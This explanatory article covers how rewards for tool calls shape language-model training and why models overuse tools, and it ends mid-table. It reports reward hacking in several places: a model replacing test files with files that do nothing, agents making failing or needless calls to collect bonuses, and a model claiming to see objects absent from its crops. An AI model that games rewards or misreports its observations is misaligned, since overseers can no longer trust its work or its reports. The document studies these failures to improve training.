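# Rewarding Correct and Necessary Tool Use Instead of Tool-Call Frequency

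## How assistants are trained to call tools

Tool use means letting a language model send requests to outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, while it answers a question. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its knowledge comes from its training text. Without tools, it has no access to yesterday's news, and many models still make mistakes in long arithmetic. Tools address both problems, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now routinely search the web and run code.

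During training, models learn both how to call tools and how often to call them. Developers influence the frequency through what they reward. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, and rewarding the calls themselves encourages them, so a model can learn to make calls that add nothing under either scheme. Developers can instead reward only the calls that were necessary and correctly made, but they then need a way to identify those calls.

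### From request to answer

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, uses a question about the weather in Paris as an example. The programmer's application sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the weather tool and gives Paris as the location argument. The application runs the lookup and gets a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the whole exchange, including the result, back to the model, which writes the answer the user sees.

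A model can only emit tokens, as Nathan Lambert points out in the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, so it cannot contact a tool such as a weather service directly. A surrounding program, the harness, finds the tool calls in the model's output, executes them and adds the results to the context, the running text that the model reads before it writes the next token. By default, OpenAI lets the model decide whether to call zero, one or several tools, but a programmer can force a call or forbid all calls.

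Harder questions take several rounds. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a very small open model to answer questions that link several facts from Wikipedia. For example, to find out where the director of a certain film was born, the model must find the director's name before it can search for the birthplace. Each time the model completes a query, generation stops, the search engine inserts its top five passages, and generation resumes. An attempt usually ends with an answer, but it is cut off if it reaches 10 turns or 8,192 tokens. A complete attempt, including its reasoning, calls, results and answer, is called a rollout.

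### Learning from examples and from pairs

The simplest training method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect successful rollouts and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the same tokens. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system of simulated work environments for training agents, filters its examples first and includes some in which the agent recovers from a tool error. The model learns to produce only what the agent wrote, including its tool calls. It sees tool results as context but does not learn to reproduce them; otherwise, as Jayadas and colleagues remark, it would be learning to predict text it did not generate.

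Plain imitation does not distinguish useful tool calls from wasted ones. In its comparison of training methods, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, describes imitation as giving every example the same weight of 1. If a good example contains a pointless search, the model learns the search too. Imitation can also tie a model too tightly to one route when several would work, according to *PACT* (2026), a study of training for multi-step tool use.

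Toolformer, a 2023 system that Lambert describes, got around the first problem. The model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, a program executed them, and the developers kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. They then trained the model on the resulting text. So one of the earliest methods for training tool use already tested whether each call was useful. Some recent training methods for search agents use much the same idea, rewarding each step for the information it gains.

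Preference training works from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the version that most of the tool-use literature borrows, DPO for short. The developer supplies two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one *w* and a dispreferred one *l*, and training minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred response, *w*, and π₀(w) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The second logarithm compares the same two probabilities for the dispreferred response, *l*. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of *w* relative to *l*, compared with the frozen copy. Training gives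 the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Preference pairs can teach a model to make fewer tool calls, which single examples cannot. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) built pairs from rollouts on the same mathematics question, preferring a rollout with no call or one call to a rollout with many. Both rollouts reach the right answer, so the model learns from the difference in the number of calls. Preference training has become somewhat less popular, however. Lambert reports that it still works, but that the leading laboratories now focus on reinforcement learning.

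### Reinforcement learning and the group average

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Mathematics and factual questions suit this method because a short program can compare the model's answer with a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says both models learned how and when to use tools through reinforcement learning.

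Most of the experiments on tool overuse rely on one algorithm or its close relatives, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts, and each rollout i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Subtracting the group's mean reward adjusts for the question's difficulty, so a correct answer earns little credit if nearly every rollout was correct and much more if the others failed. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. The group mean provides that estimate without a second network. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are, puts all questions on a common scale.

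If two rollouts in a group of five earn 1 for a correct answer and the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The correct rollouts therefore get an advantage of about +1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the correct rollouts and lowers it for the wrong ones. To keep the change small, the training objective caps how much any one update can gain from shifting a probability and penalizes drift from a frozen reference model.

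When all five rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, no matter how many of the answers were wrong. *Cowork-Gym* drops such groups. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that these groups explain one of their results. Training with a reward given only for an exact match with the reference answer raised their model's average accuracy over seven question sets from 9.2% to 27.1%, while two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words raised it to 30.5% and 30.7%. Such a small model rarely produces exact matches, so many groups would have received only zeros. This explanation remains a conjecture because the researchers did not record the spread of rewards within groups, and the comparison rests on a single model with three runs per reward.

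When the reward depends only on the answer, the formula gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts above searched once, and the other ran the same search three times. Both rollouts get an advantage of +1.22, which also applies to the two repeated searches.

### What the reward pays for

The reward in that example is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is simple to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which step helped. Lambert counts this among the problems with current practice, where one score may have to cover a rollout hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

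A process reward scores the steps on the way to an answer. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises the scores, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. In tool use, a process reward can give a useless search a low score even when the rollout reaches a correct answer. However, this method requires judging every step, and those judgements can be wrong.

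A call bonus is a cruder method that adds reward whenever the model makes a tool call, whether or not the call helps. Even a small bonus can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose all five rollouts answer correctly, but one also makes a search and earns an extra 0.05. The rewards are 1.05 and four times 1, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the searching rollout gets an advantage of +2 while the rest get −0.5. A lone correct answer among four wrong ones produces the same advantages. On questions the model already answers reliably, a bonus of 0.05 can therefore affect training as strongly as correctness does on difficult questions. The same is true of a small penalty on calls, with the signs reversed.

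Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* retells the standard example of a program trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program circled a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race. Language models also hack rewards, and Lambert cites rollouts in which the model replaced the test files meant to check its work with files that did nothing.

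Reward and success can also diverge in less extreme cases. Jayadas and colleagues tried a partial-credit reward that gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the proper format. In the longest set of runs, it reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers, 20.5% against 21.6% and 21.9%. It also came last on the separate test questions, with 30.9% against 31.8% and 35.2%. Choosing among the three by training reward alone would therefore have selected the least accurate one.

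### Needed or not, called or not

There are four cases, depending on whether a task needs a tool and whether the model calls one. Three small tasks can illustrate them: finding 10% of 250, multiplying two eight-digit numbers, and giving today's exchange rate between the euro and the yen.

| | The model calls a tool | The model answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| **The task needs a tool** | It looks up today's rate, or gives the long multiplication to a calculator. | It states a rate remembered from its training data, or writes a product with wrong digits in the middle (underuse). |
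| **The task does not need a tool** | It sends 10% of 250 to a calculator (overuse). | It answers 25. |

The percentage belongs in the lower row because practically any current model can calculate it without a tool. The exchange rate belongs in the upper row because no model can supply today's rate alone, as it did not exist when training ended. The multiplication belongs in the upper row for a model that gets it wrong and in the lower row for a model that reliably gets it right. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts model behaviour into these same four cases, and therefore defines need separately for each model, by how consistently it succeeds without tools.

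The number of calls doesn't distinguish these cases. A model that uses a calculator for the percentage and guesses the exchange rate makes one call, and so does a model that looks up the exchange rate and works out the percentage without a tool. An outcome reward works better in the upper row, where skipping the call usually produces a wrong answer. In the lower row, it gives the same reward with or without the call, because the answer is 25 either way.

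### What an unnecessary call costs

The lower row matters mainly because tool calls use resources, most visibly time. A model normally stops generating while it waits for a result. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that this waiting took up 16% to 37% of total running time on three sets of agent tasks. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the median wait was 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts tool execution at 13% to 48% of running time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a smaller share, with 71% to 98% of running time spent on the model's own computation. Differences in tasks and tools probably explain much of the gap. These shares cover all calls, including useful ones. Even where tool execution takes a small share, a needless call adds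 computation as well as waiting, because the model has to run again after each result.

Tool calls also cost money. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.03 to $1.92 for a 20-minute session of running code, depending on memory, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. It also bills for the tokens in the retrieved text at the model's usual rate. For two of its older small models, it bills a flat 8,000 input tokens per search, which gives some idea of how much text one query can bring in. Even at one cent per search, the fees add up for a service that answers millions of questions.

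That retrieved text also lengthens the context. Lambert warns that search results can flood it, so harnesses have to shorten or summarise them. The extra text may also make models less accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did worse on easy arithmetic problems when given tools. They interpret this as an effect of the added context, but did not isolate the cause.

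Finally, unnecessary tool calls create privacy and security risks. According to OpenAI's guide, a call passes data to other software, so its arguments carry data out of the conversation. If a user pastes in a medical letter and asks what a word means, a needless search may send the patient's name or diagnosis to a search company. OpenAI also describes retrieved web text as going to the model alongside the user's prompt. The model reads both as tokens in one context, so anyone who can publish a web page can put instructions in front of the model, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A search is sometimes worth that risk, but it gains nothing if the model already knows the answer.

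## What happens when training pays for tool calls

Developers add call bonuses because a model that handles a tool badly may stop using it before learning to use it well. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images as well as text. The model had two tools, one to enlarge part of an image and one to pick out frames from a video. At first it called a tool in 20.2% of its rollouts, and 40.6% of those rollouts ran into an error. It was right 23.2% of the time when it used a tool and 49.5% when it reasoned in text alone. Training therefore favoured text, and tool use fell to zero.

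Training the model to imitate 7,500 example rollouts did not prevent it from abandoning tools. It began reinforcement learning with tool calls in about 55% of its rollouts. Without a bonus for tool calls, that share fell to zero within 240 training steps. Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap". They say it happens because early calls often fail and because many training questions don't need a tool, so the model loses little by not using one. The second cause makes the collapse harder to judge, because making no calls is correct when a question doesn't need a tool.

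Other groups had the same problem. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, call it "interaction collapse". Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, found that their model tended not to zoom into images and was poor at choosing where to zoom. All three groups responded by rewarding tool calls, in different ways.

### Two bonus designs

Pixel Reasoner's reward for a rollout is

reward = correct + α · max(H − rate, 0) · used + β · min(N − n, 0)

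Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, *used* is 1 if the rollout called a tool, *n* is the number of calls, and *rate* is the share of rollouts on the same question that called a tool. Su and colleagues set α = 0.5, H = 0.3, β = 0.05 and N = 1, with eight rollouts per question. If one rollout in eight calls a tool, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three do, none gets a bonus. The last term subtracts 0.05 for every call after the first.

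A bonus that fades as tool use rises can sustain only a limited amount of needless calling. By the formula, if calls neither help nor hurt, the bonus stops encouraging them once 30% of rollouts contain one. If a call lowers accuracy by five percentage points, the gain and loss balance at a rate of 20%, where 0.5 × (0.3 − rate) = 0.05. In the actual training run, tool use fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 and then climbed to around 80% of rollouts, well above the 30% at which the bonus ends. Su and colleagues attribute the high rate to the many visually demanding questions in the training set. The model averaged 77.5 over four test sets, compared with 75.0 for the version trained without the bonus.

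The same experiments produced a clear case of reward hacking. One variant had learned only from flawless examples, none of which showed recovery from a mistake. It kept making tool calls even as they failed more and more often. It earned the bonus just for making a call, then worked out the answer in text and earned the reward for correctness too. OpenAI has described a related behavior in a deployed model, which used a web browser as a calculator after training had rewarded web use.

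DeepEyes also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a single zoom tool and makes its bonus depend on the answer:

reward = accuracy + format + (bonus, if the answer is correct and the rollout zoomed at least once)

The format term penalises badly structured output. Zheng and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives, one without the bonus and one that gave it even when the answer was wrong. They also trained a version that reasoned only in text. The table shows percent accuracy on V\*, a test of small details in large photographs, and on HR-Bench, a similar test at two image resolutions.

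| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text-only reasoning | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any answer | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for correct answers | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The bonus for correct answers came out best of the three rewards, but the margins need careful interpretation. V\* has only 191 questions, so the 2.7-point lead there amounts to five questions. On HR-Bench 4K, the model trained without the bonus scored a surprisingly low 53.4%. It had stopped zooming, so it should have performed much like the text-only version, which scored 75.4%. Something else probably went wrong in that run, and if so, the comparison overstates the bonus's effect. Compared with text-only training, the full method gains a great deal at the highest resolution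 and almost nothing elsewhere.

With the unconditional bonus, the model kept zooming a little, and the amount stayed flat instead of growing out of control. This is expected from a once-only bonus because it doesn't reward a second call. Once every rollout zooms, they all get the same bonus, and subtracting the group average cancels it.

### How much the size of the bonus matters

A bonus for each call behaves differently, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies every extra call, as it did the single rewarded search in the earlier example. Take four rollouts on one question, all correct, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls, and a bonus of 0.1 per call. They earn 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so the GRPO advantages are

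−1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34

Training makes the rollout with no calls less likely, although it was correct and cheapest, and makes the one with three calls more likely.

A smaller bonus gives the same numbers. If every rollout is correct and rollout i makes n_i calls at a bonus of b each, its reward is 1 + b·n_i. The group mean is 1 + b·mean(n) and the standard deviation is b·std(n), so

A_i = b·(n_i − mean(n)) / (b·std(n)) = (n_i − mean(n)) / std(n)

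The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.001 per call trains the model as strongly as a bonus of 0.1, at least until the bonus becomes as small as the constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With no bonus, the four rewards are equal, so all four advantages are 0 and the effect disappears.

The size of the bonus does matter when some answers are wrong. Suppose two of the four rollouts are wrong and make no calls, one is correct with no call, and one is correct with one call. With a bonus of 0.1, the call raises a correct rollout's advantage from 0.90 to 1.09. With a bonus of 0.01, the difference shrinks to about 0.02. So the distortion is worst on questions the model always gets right, where it least needs a tool. Those questions become more common as the model improves.

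Zhao, Lin and colleagues observed this effect in training. Their model writes Python code to examine images and videos, and its reward adds 0.1 per call when the answer is correct. They counted correct rollouts that received negative advantages because others in the group had made more calls, and they say training suppresses useful behaviour in such cases. They first stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which in the example above leaves advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The signs are the same as before, but the sizes are now in proportion to the bonus. They also generated more groups than they needed and kept those with the widest spread of rewards. The all-correct group above has a standard deviation of 0.11 and the half-wrong group 0.53, so this rule tends to discard groups in which only the number of calls varies. After these changes, the share of penalised correct rollouts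 fell substantially.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues' results are also the best evidence for rewarding each call. When they removed the bonus, the average number of calls dropped quickly and stayed low. The model trained without the bonus was slightly more accurate over seven test sets at first, but fell behind the model trained with it after about 500 steps. The model trained with the bonus made more and more calls as training went on, which they present as a sign of sustained interaction. But the count would have risen under this reward whether or not the extra calls were useful, so only the accuracy figures support their case.

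### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

If a bonus for each tool call has no upper limit and doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, it can outweigh the reward for correctness. At 0.1 per call, a wrong answer with 11 calls earns 1.1, while a correct answer with no calls earns 1.0. In a group of those two rollouts, the wrong one gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one gets −1.

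Capping the total bonus below 1 prevents this, because every correct rollout then outscores every wrong one. *Waking Up Blind* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, rewards the variety of tools a rollout uses but caps the bonus for each tool and in total, explicitly to stop models from earning reward through excessive calls. DeepEyes allows at most six zooms per rollout, so a per-call bonus of 0.1 could add no more than 0.6. Pixel Reasoner, DeepEyes and *PyVision-RL* all restrict their bonuses in some way, so the 11-call case is a derivation that their experiments don't test.

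Even with a cap, a model can increase its reward by making tool calls that lower its accuracy. Training raises the average reward over many attempts, so a fixed bonus of 0.1 offsets an accuracy loss of up to ten percentage points. If using a tool lowers accuracy from 95% to 86%, the average reward still rises from 0.95 to 0.96.

### Paying only for correct answers

The usual fix is the DeepEyes condition, which withholds the tool-call bonus when the answer is wrong. A model that answers correctly still earns the bonus even if it didn't need the call, although Zheng and colleagues say the condition discourages unnecessary actions.

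Consider a question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time without the tool and 90% of the time with it, perhaps because the result distracts it. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 if the rollout used the tool. The average rewards are

without the tool: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
with the tool: 0.90 × 1.1 = 0.99

Training therefore favours the tool, although using it doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. This remains true until accuracy with the tool falls below 0.95 / 1.1, about 86%. *PyVision-RL* gives a bonus of 0.1 for every call, so three calls multiply a rollout's reward by 1.3 and lower the break-even accuracy to 73%. Normalising within the group doesn't change which option earns more reward, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards on a question in the same way.

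Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that shows where the problem comes from. When the reward depends only on correctness, the value of making a call at some point in a rollout is

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call)

When only correctness is rewarded, the expected gain from a tool call is positive only if the call helps. A bonus b for calls that accompany correct answers adds b · P(correct | call) to that gain. This extra term is largest on easy questions, where the model least needs the tool. For example, a useless call earns the bonus 95% of the time on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, but only 20% of the time on a question it gets right 20% of the time.

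The finished models behave much as this predicts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and a third model, CodeV, with and without their tools. All three called a tool on more than 94% of questions, yet the tool raised accuracy by three points at most and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes did slightly worse on V\* with its zoom tool than without it. Zheng and colleagues reported that late in training their model zoomed less often and "only when needed". Both reports of how often the model zooms can be true, since the bonus rewards only the first zoom on a question and the model can make fewer zooms per question without losing it. But a model that zooms on nearly every question is not zooming only when needed.

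Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the DeepEyes training and tracked how the model used the tool's results. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the tool less as training went on. To test whether it looked at the enlarged image, they replaced its first crop with one that did not contain the object in question. The model claimed to see the object in 51.7% of these crops at the start of training and in all of them by the end, so it had learned to zoom in but ignore the resulting image.

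They attribute the unnecessary zooming to the training questions, many of which the model could answer without it, but they did not isolate the effect of the bonus. The two explanations are compatible, because a conditional bonus encourages unnecessary zooming on exactly those questions. Models can also overuse tools without any bonus, so the audit cannot show how much of the overuse the bonus caused.

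### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this problem long before language models used tools. In a 1999 paper on reward shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which behavior is best. One of their examples was a soccer-playing robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. A bonus for tool calls similarly rewards a model for making calls, whether or not they help with the task.

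Their answer uses a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to each state s that expresses how promising that state is. For a language model, the state is everything in the rollout so far. A step from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if they count in full. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a rollout add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. All rollouts on a question start from the same state, and by convention the potential after the final answer is zero. The total is therefore the same whatever the model does, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any extra reward that lacks this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

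A bonus for each tool call is not potential-based shaping. The nearest potential is Φ(s) = 0.1 × the number of calls so far, which gives 0.1 for each call. But when the model answers after three calls, the potential drops from 0.3 to zero, and a final reward of −0.3 cancels the whole bonus. An ordinary call bonus has no such deduction, so its total grows with the number of calls. This does not mean that the bonus does harm in every task. If a tool raises accuracy from 20% to 90%, calling it is best with or without the bonus.

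Potential-based shaping does little to prevent the learning trap, at least in the standard version of GRPO. It adds the same constant to every rollout's total, and subtracting the group average removes that constant, so shaping neither distorts training nor encourages practice. It helps only in algorithms that assign credit step by step, where early hints can speed up learning.

Training can encourage a model to practice using tools without rewarding the calls themselves. Cui and colleagues first had a model imitate its own rollouts in which a tool had turned failure into success. They then trained it with a reward for correct answers only, mostly on questions where a tool result changed the outcome. In their comparison, the model matched DeepEyes on V\*, at 84.3%, and beat it on HR-Bench 8K, by 74.9% to 69.8%. The two models had different tools and training questions, so the comparison can't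 settle whether bonuses help in general, but it shows that a model can learn to make useful calls without one.

### Rewarding the tools a task requires

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, kept the extra rewards and tied them to particular tools. They argue that zooming is a poor test of tool use because it often adds only 2% to 5% to accuracy, and reinforcement learning without tools can match that. So they rotated or flipped training images, or asked about tiny regions, and thereby knew which tool each question required. Their model, CodeVision, writes code to manipulate the image. Its reward has three parts:

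reward = outcome + strategy − 0.5 × penalties

The outcome part of the reward covers the answer and its format. The strategy part adds up to 1 for using the required tools, divided equally among them. The model receives the share for a rotation only the first time it applies the right one. The reward for a crop depends on how much it overlaps the correct region, and later crops are rewarded only for improving on the best overlap so far. Rollouts that use exactly the required tools in the right order receive a further bonus.

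Guo and colleagues decided when to reward optional tools (those not marked as required), such as raising the contrast of a blurry image, by comparing eight rollouts on the same question. If rollouts with an optional tool were correct more often than those without one, and at most one rollout without one was correct, each correct rollout with an optional tool received a bonus proportional to the difference in accuracy. For example, suppose five rollouts raise the contrast and four of them are correct, while the other three use no optional tool and one is correct. The difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so with the paper's weight of 0.2, the bonus is about 0.09.

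This comparison estimates whether a tool helped, which a plain call bonus never does, but it uses only eight rollouts. If a single rollout uses an optional tool and happens to be correct, while one of the other seven is correct, the estimated benefit is 0.86, based on one success with the tool. Guo and colleagues also added a flat bonus for any correct rollout with at least one optional tool. This is another conditional call bonus, with the same weakness as in the 0.99 versus 0.95 example. They cite the steady rise in reward from optional tools as evidence that the model was discovering useful ones, but unnecessary calls on easy questions would also make that reward rise.

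During training, Guo and colleagues saw rollouts that exploited the detailed rewards. Some tried every rotation in turn to be sure of hitting the required one. Others kept cropping for tiny gains in overlap long after the answer was clear, or rotated images that were already upright. In one example from a model trained without penalties, the first call turned the image upright, but further rotations spoiled it and led to a wrong answer. Rewarding only improvement in overlap resembles potential-based shaping, since the rewards add up to the best overlap reached. But nothing later subtracts that total, so another crop can still be worth making for the reward even if it doesn't help answer the question.

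CodeVision's three penalties target these habits, and each subtracts 0.5 from a rollout's reward. The first applies if the rollout takes more tool turns than the number of required tools plus one, which allows one mistake. The second applies if it reaches the right answer after a crop that barely touches the correct region. The third applies if it rotates or flips an image when the question requires no tool.

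Guo and colleagues then removed each part in turn from their 7-billion-parameter model. Every image in MVToolBench, their own test, needs both reorienting and cropping.

| Version | V\* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| After imitation only | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| Full reward | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Without the strategy reward | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Without the penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |

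Removing the strategy reward did the most harm on MVToolBench, where tools are essential. Removing the penalties did the most harm on V\*, where tools are often optional, and left the model less accurate than before training. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, argue that "mere tool invocation" is an inaccurate proxy for whether a call was needed. CodeVision's rewards came closer to measuring need, but they still did harm on V\* when unnecessary calls were not penalised. The ablation covers only one model. It also removes the strategy reward as a whole, so it does not show how much the comparison between rollouts contributed or whether the flat bonus helped at all.

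## Why models overuse tools when only the answer is rewarded

Models make needless tool calls even when training doesn't reward them for calling tools. Zeng and colleagues measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. Each of 16 models first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of those attempts, and as complex otherwise. The models then received an optional Python interpreter.

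| Models (group averages) | Simple: accuracy without and with tool | Simple: calls per question | Complex: accuracy without and with tool | Complex: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models from 2025 | 93.2%, 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4%, 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2%, 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3%, 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six general open models | 95.8%, 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1%, 15.6% | 0.93 |

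The models averaged about 0.93 calls per simple question, nearly as many as they made per complex question. With the tool, accuracy rose where the models were weak and fell where they were strong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on its complex questions and fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on its simple ones.

Both effects on accuracy are probably smaller than they look. The same eight attempts sort the questions and supply the no-tool baseline, so luck in those attempts affects both. A model that solves a problem half the time may happen to solve it in six of eight attempts. The problem is then classed as simple, but the model's accuracy on it will tend to be lower in a second test, with or without a tool. GLM-4.6 lost five points on simple questions but made only 0.09 calls per question, so its calls could explain the whole loss only if more than half of them turned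 a right answer into a wrong one. The last row of the table also depends heavily on the two Llama models, which lost 38 points on average, while the four Qwen models lost 2.5.

Some of the calls on simple questions were useful, because a model can miss such a question up to half the time. SimpleTIR-7B, one of the four models trained to use tools, made 1.2 calls per simple question, and its accuracy rose from 89.9% to 96.9%. But no-tool accuracy averaged 93% or more, so most calls on these questions had no error to correct.

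Zeng and colleagues also gave models questions from a standard function-calling leaderboard along with only irrelevant tools. The top models correctly called none of the tools 80.2% of the time on average, and open models did so 62.5% of the time.

### No price on calls, and misjudged knowledge

Zeng and colleagues give two explanations, one about the reward and one about what models know of their own abilities. The explanation about the reward starts from a simple utility:

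utility = R · correct − λ · cost

R is the reward for a right answer, and λ is the weight on the cost of getting there. A call is worth making if

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call) > (λ / R) · extra cost

which can also serve as a definition of a necessary call. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, and the right-hand side disappears. A call that raises the chance of a right answer by one in ten thousand then becomes the best choice, however slow or expensive it is. This can't explain the calls to irrelevant tools, which have no chance of helping.

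The other explanation is that models underestimate what they can do without tools, which Zeng and colleagues call a "knowledge epistemic illusion". They had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, grouped the questions by the share of right answers, and counted tool calls in each group. The counts did not fall as unaided accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question on those it got right unaided more than 90% of the time, and often made none on those it got right less than 20% of the time.

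These counts show that tool calls don't follow ability, but they don't explain why. A model might misjudge its ability, or it might judge it fairly well and never act on that judgment. Zeng and colleagues measured how much a model's answers varied between attempts, which is evidence of its uncertainty, but they did not ask models to predict whether they would succeed without the tool.

They addressed misjudged knowledge with the preference training described earlier, which cut ReTool-32B's calls by 2.56 per question, or 82.8%, and Qwen3-8B's by 0.52, or 22.7%. Average accuracy rose by about three points for ReTool-32B and one point for Qwen3-8B. Results on competition problems were uneven, with Qwen3-8B falling from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) but rising from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 one. Each examination has only 30 questions, so the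 ten-point fall is a difference of three questions.

The remedy works, at least on easy problems, but its success is weak evidence about the cause. Training on preference pairs that favour fewer calls would reduce a model's calls whether or not it had misjudged its knowledge.

### More calls or better problem solving

Zeng and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning increases tool use by training three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the recipe from *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In this recipe, the model first learns to imitate worked solutions that contain code, then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per question.

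Zeng and colleagues also report a 65% increase in calls, from a different comparison. This figure matches the gap in the table above between the models trained to use tools, which average 1.42 calls per simple question, and the general open models, which average 0.86. Nearly all of that gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per simple question. Without it, the trained models average 0.87. The evidence that training adds calls therefore comes from the training runs.

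The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 could also reflect calls that helped the model solve more problems. Zeng and colleagues measured it on AIME problems, which are hard enough that extra calculation may help. Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 with code, compared with 40.0% for a version that reasoned only in text, even though the text version trained for more than twice as many steps. By the end of training, nearly 98% of the model's AIME responses contained code. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that calls and accuracy rose together on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

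Zeng and colleagues compare the number of tool calls with an upper bound, which is the number the model needed for its correct answers over 1,024 attempts when it had been trained only by imitation. Further training raised the number of calls well above this bound. But the bound comes from a weaker model, and a stronger one may solve additional problems in ways that take more code.

Their second remedy provides a better test. They continued training models that had already been through outcome-only training, but added a small penalty for each call. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer still earned −1. Even with 16 calls, a right answer earned 0.2, so right answers always scored higher than wrong ones.

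The penalty for a tool call discourages calls most when the model is already accurate. If P₀ is the model's accuracy without a call and P₁ its accuracy with one, the average rewards are 2P₀ − 1 and 1.95P₁ − 1. A call therefore increases the average reward only if P₁ is more than about 2.6% higher than P₀ in relative terms. It must raise accuracy above 97.4% if the model is right 95% of the time without it, but only above 20.5% if the model is right 20% of the time.

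The table gives percent correct, with calls per question in parentheses.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
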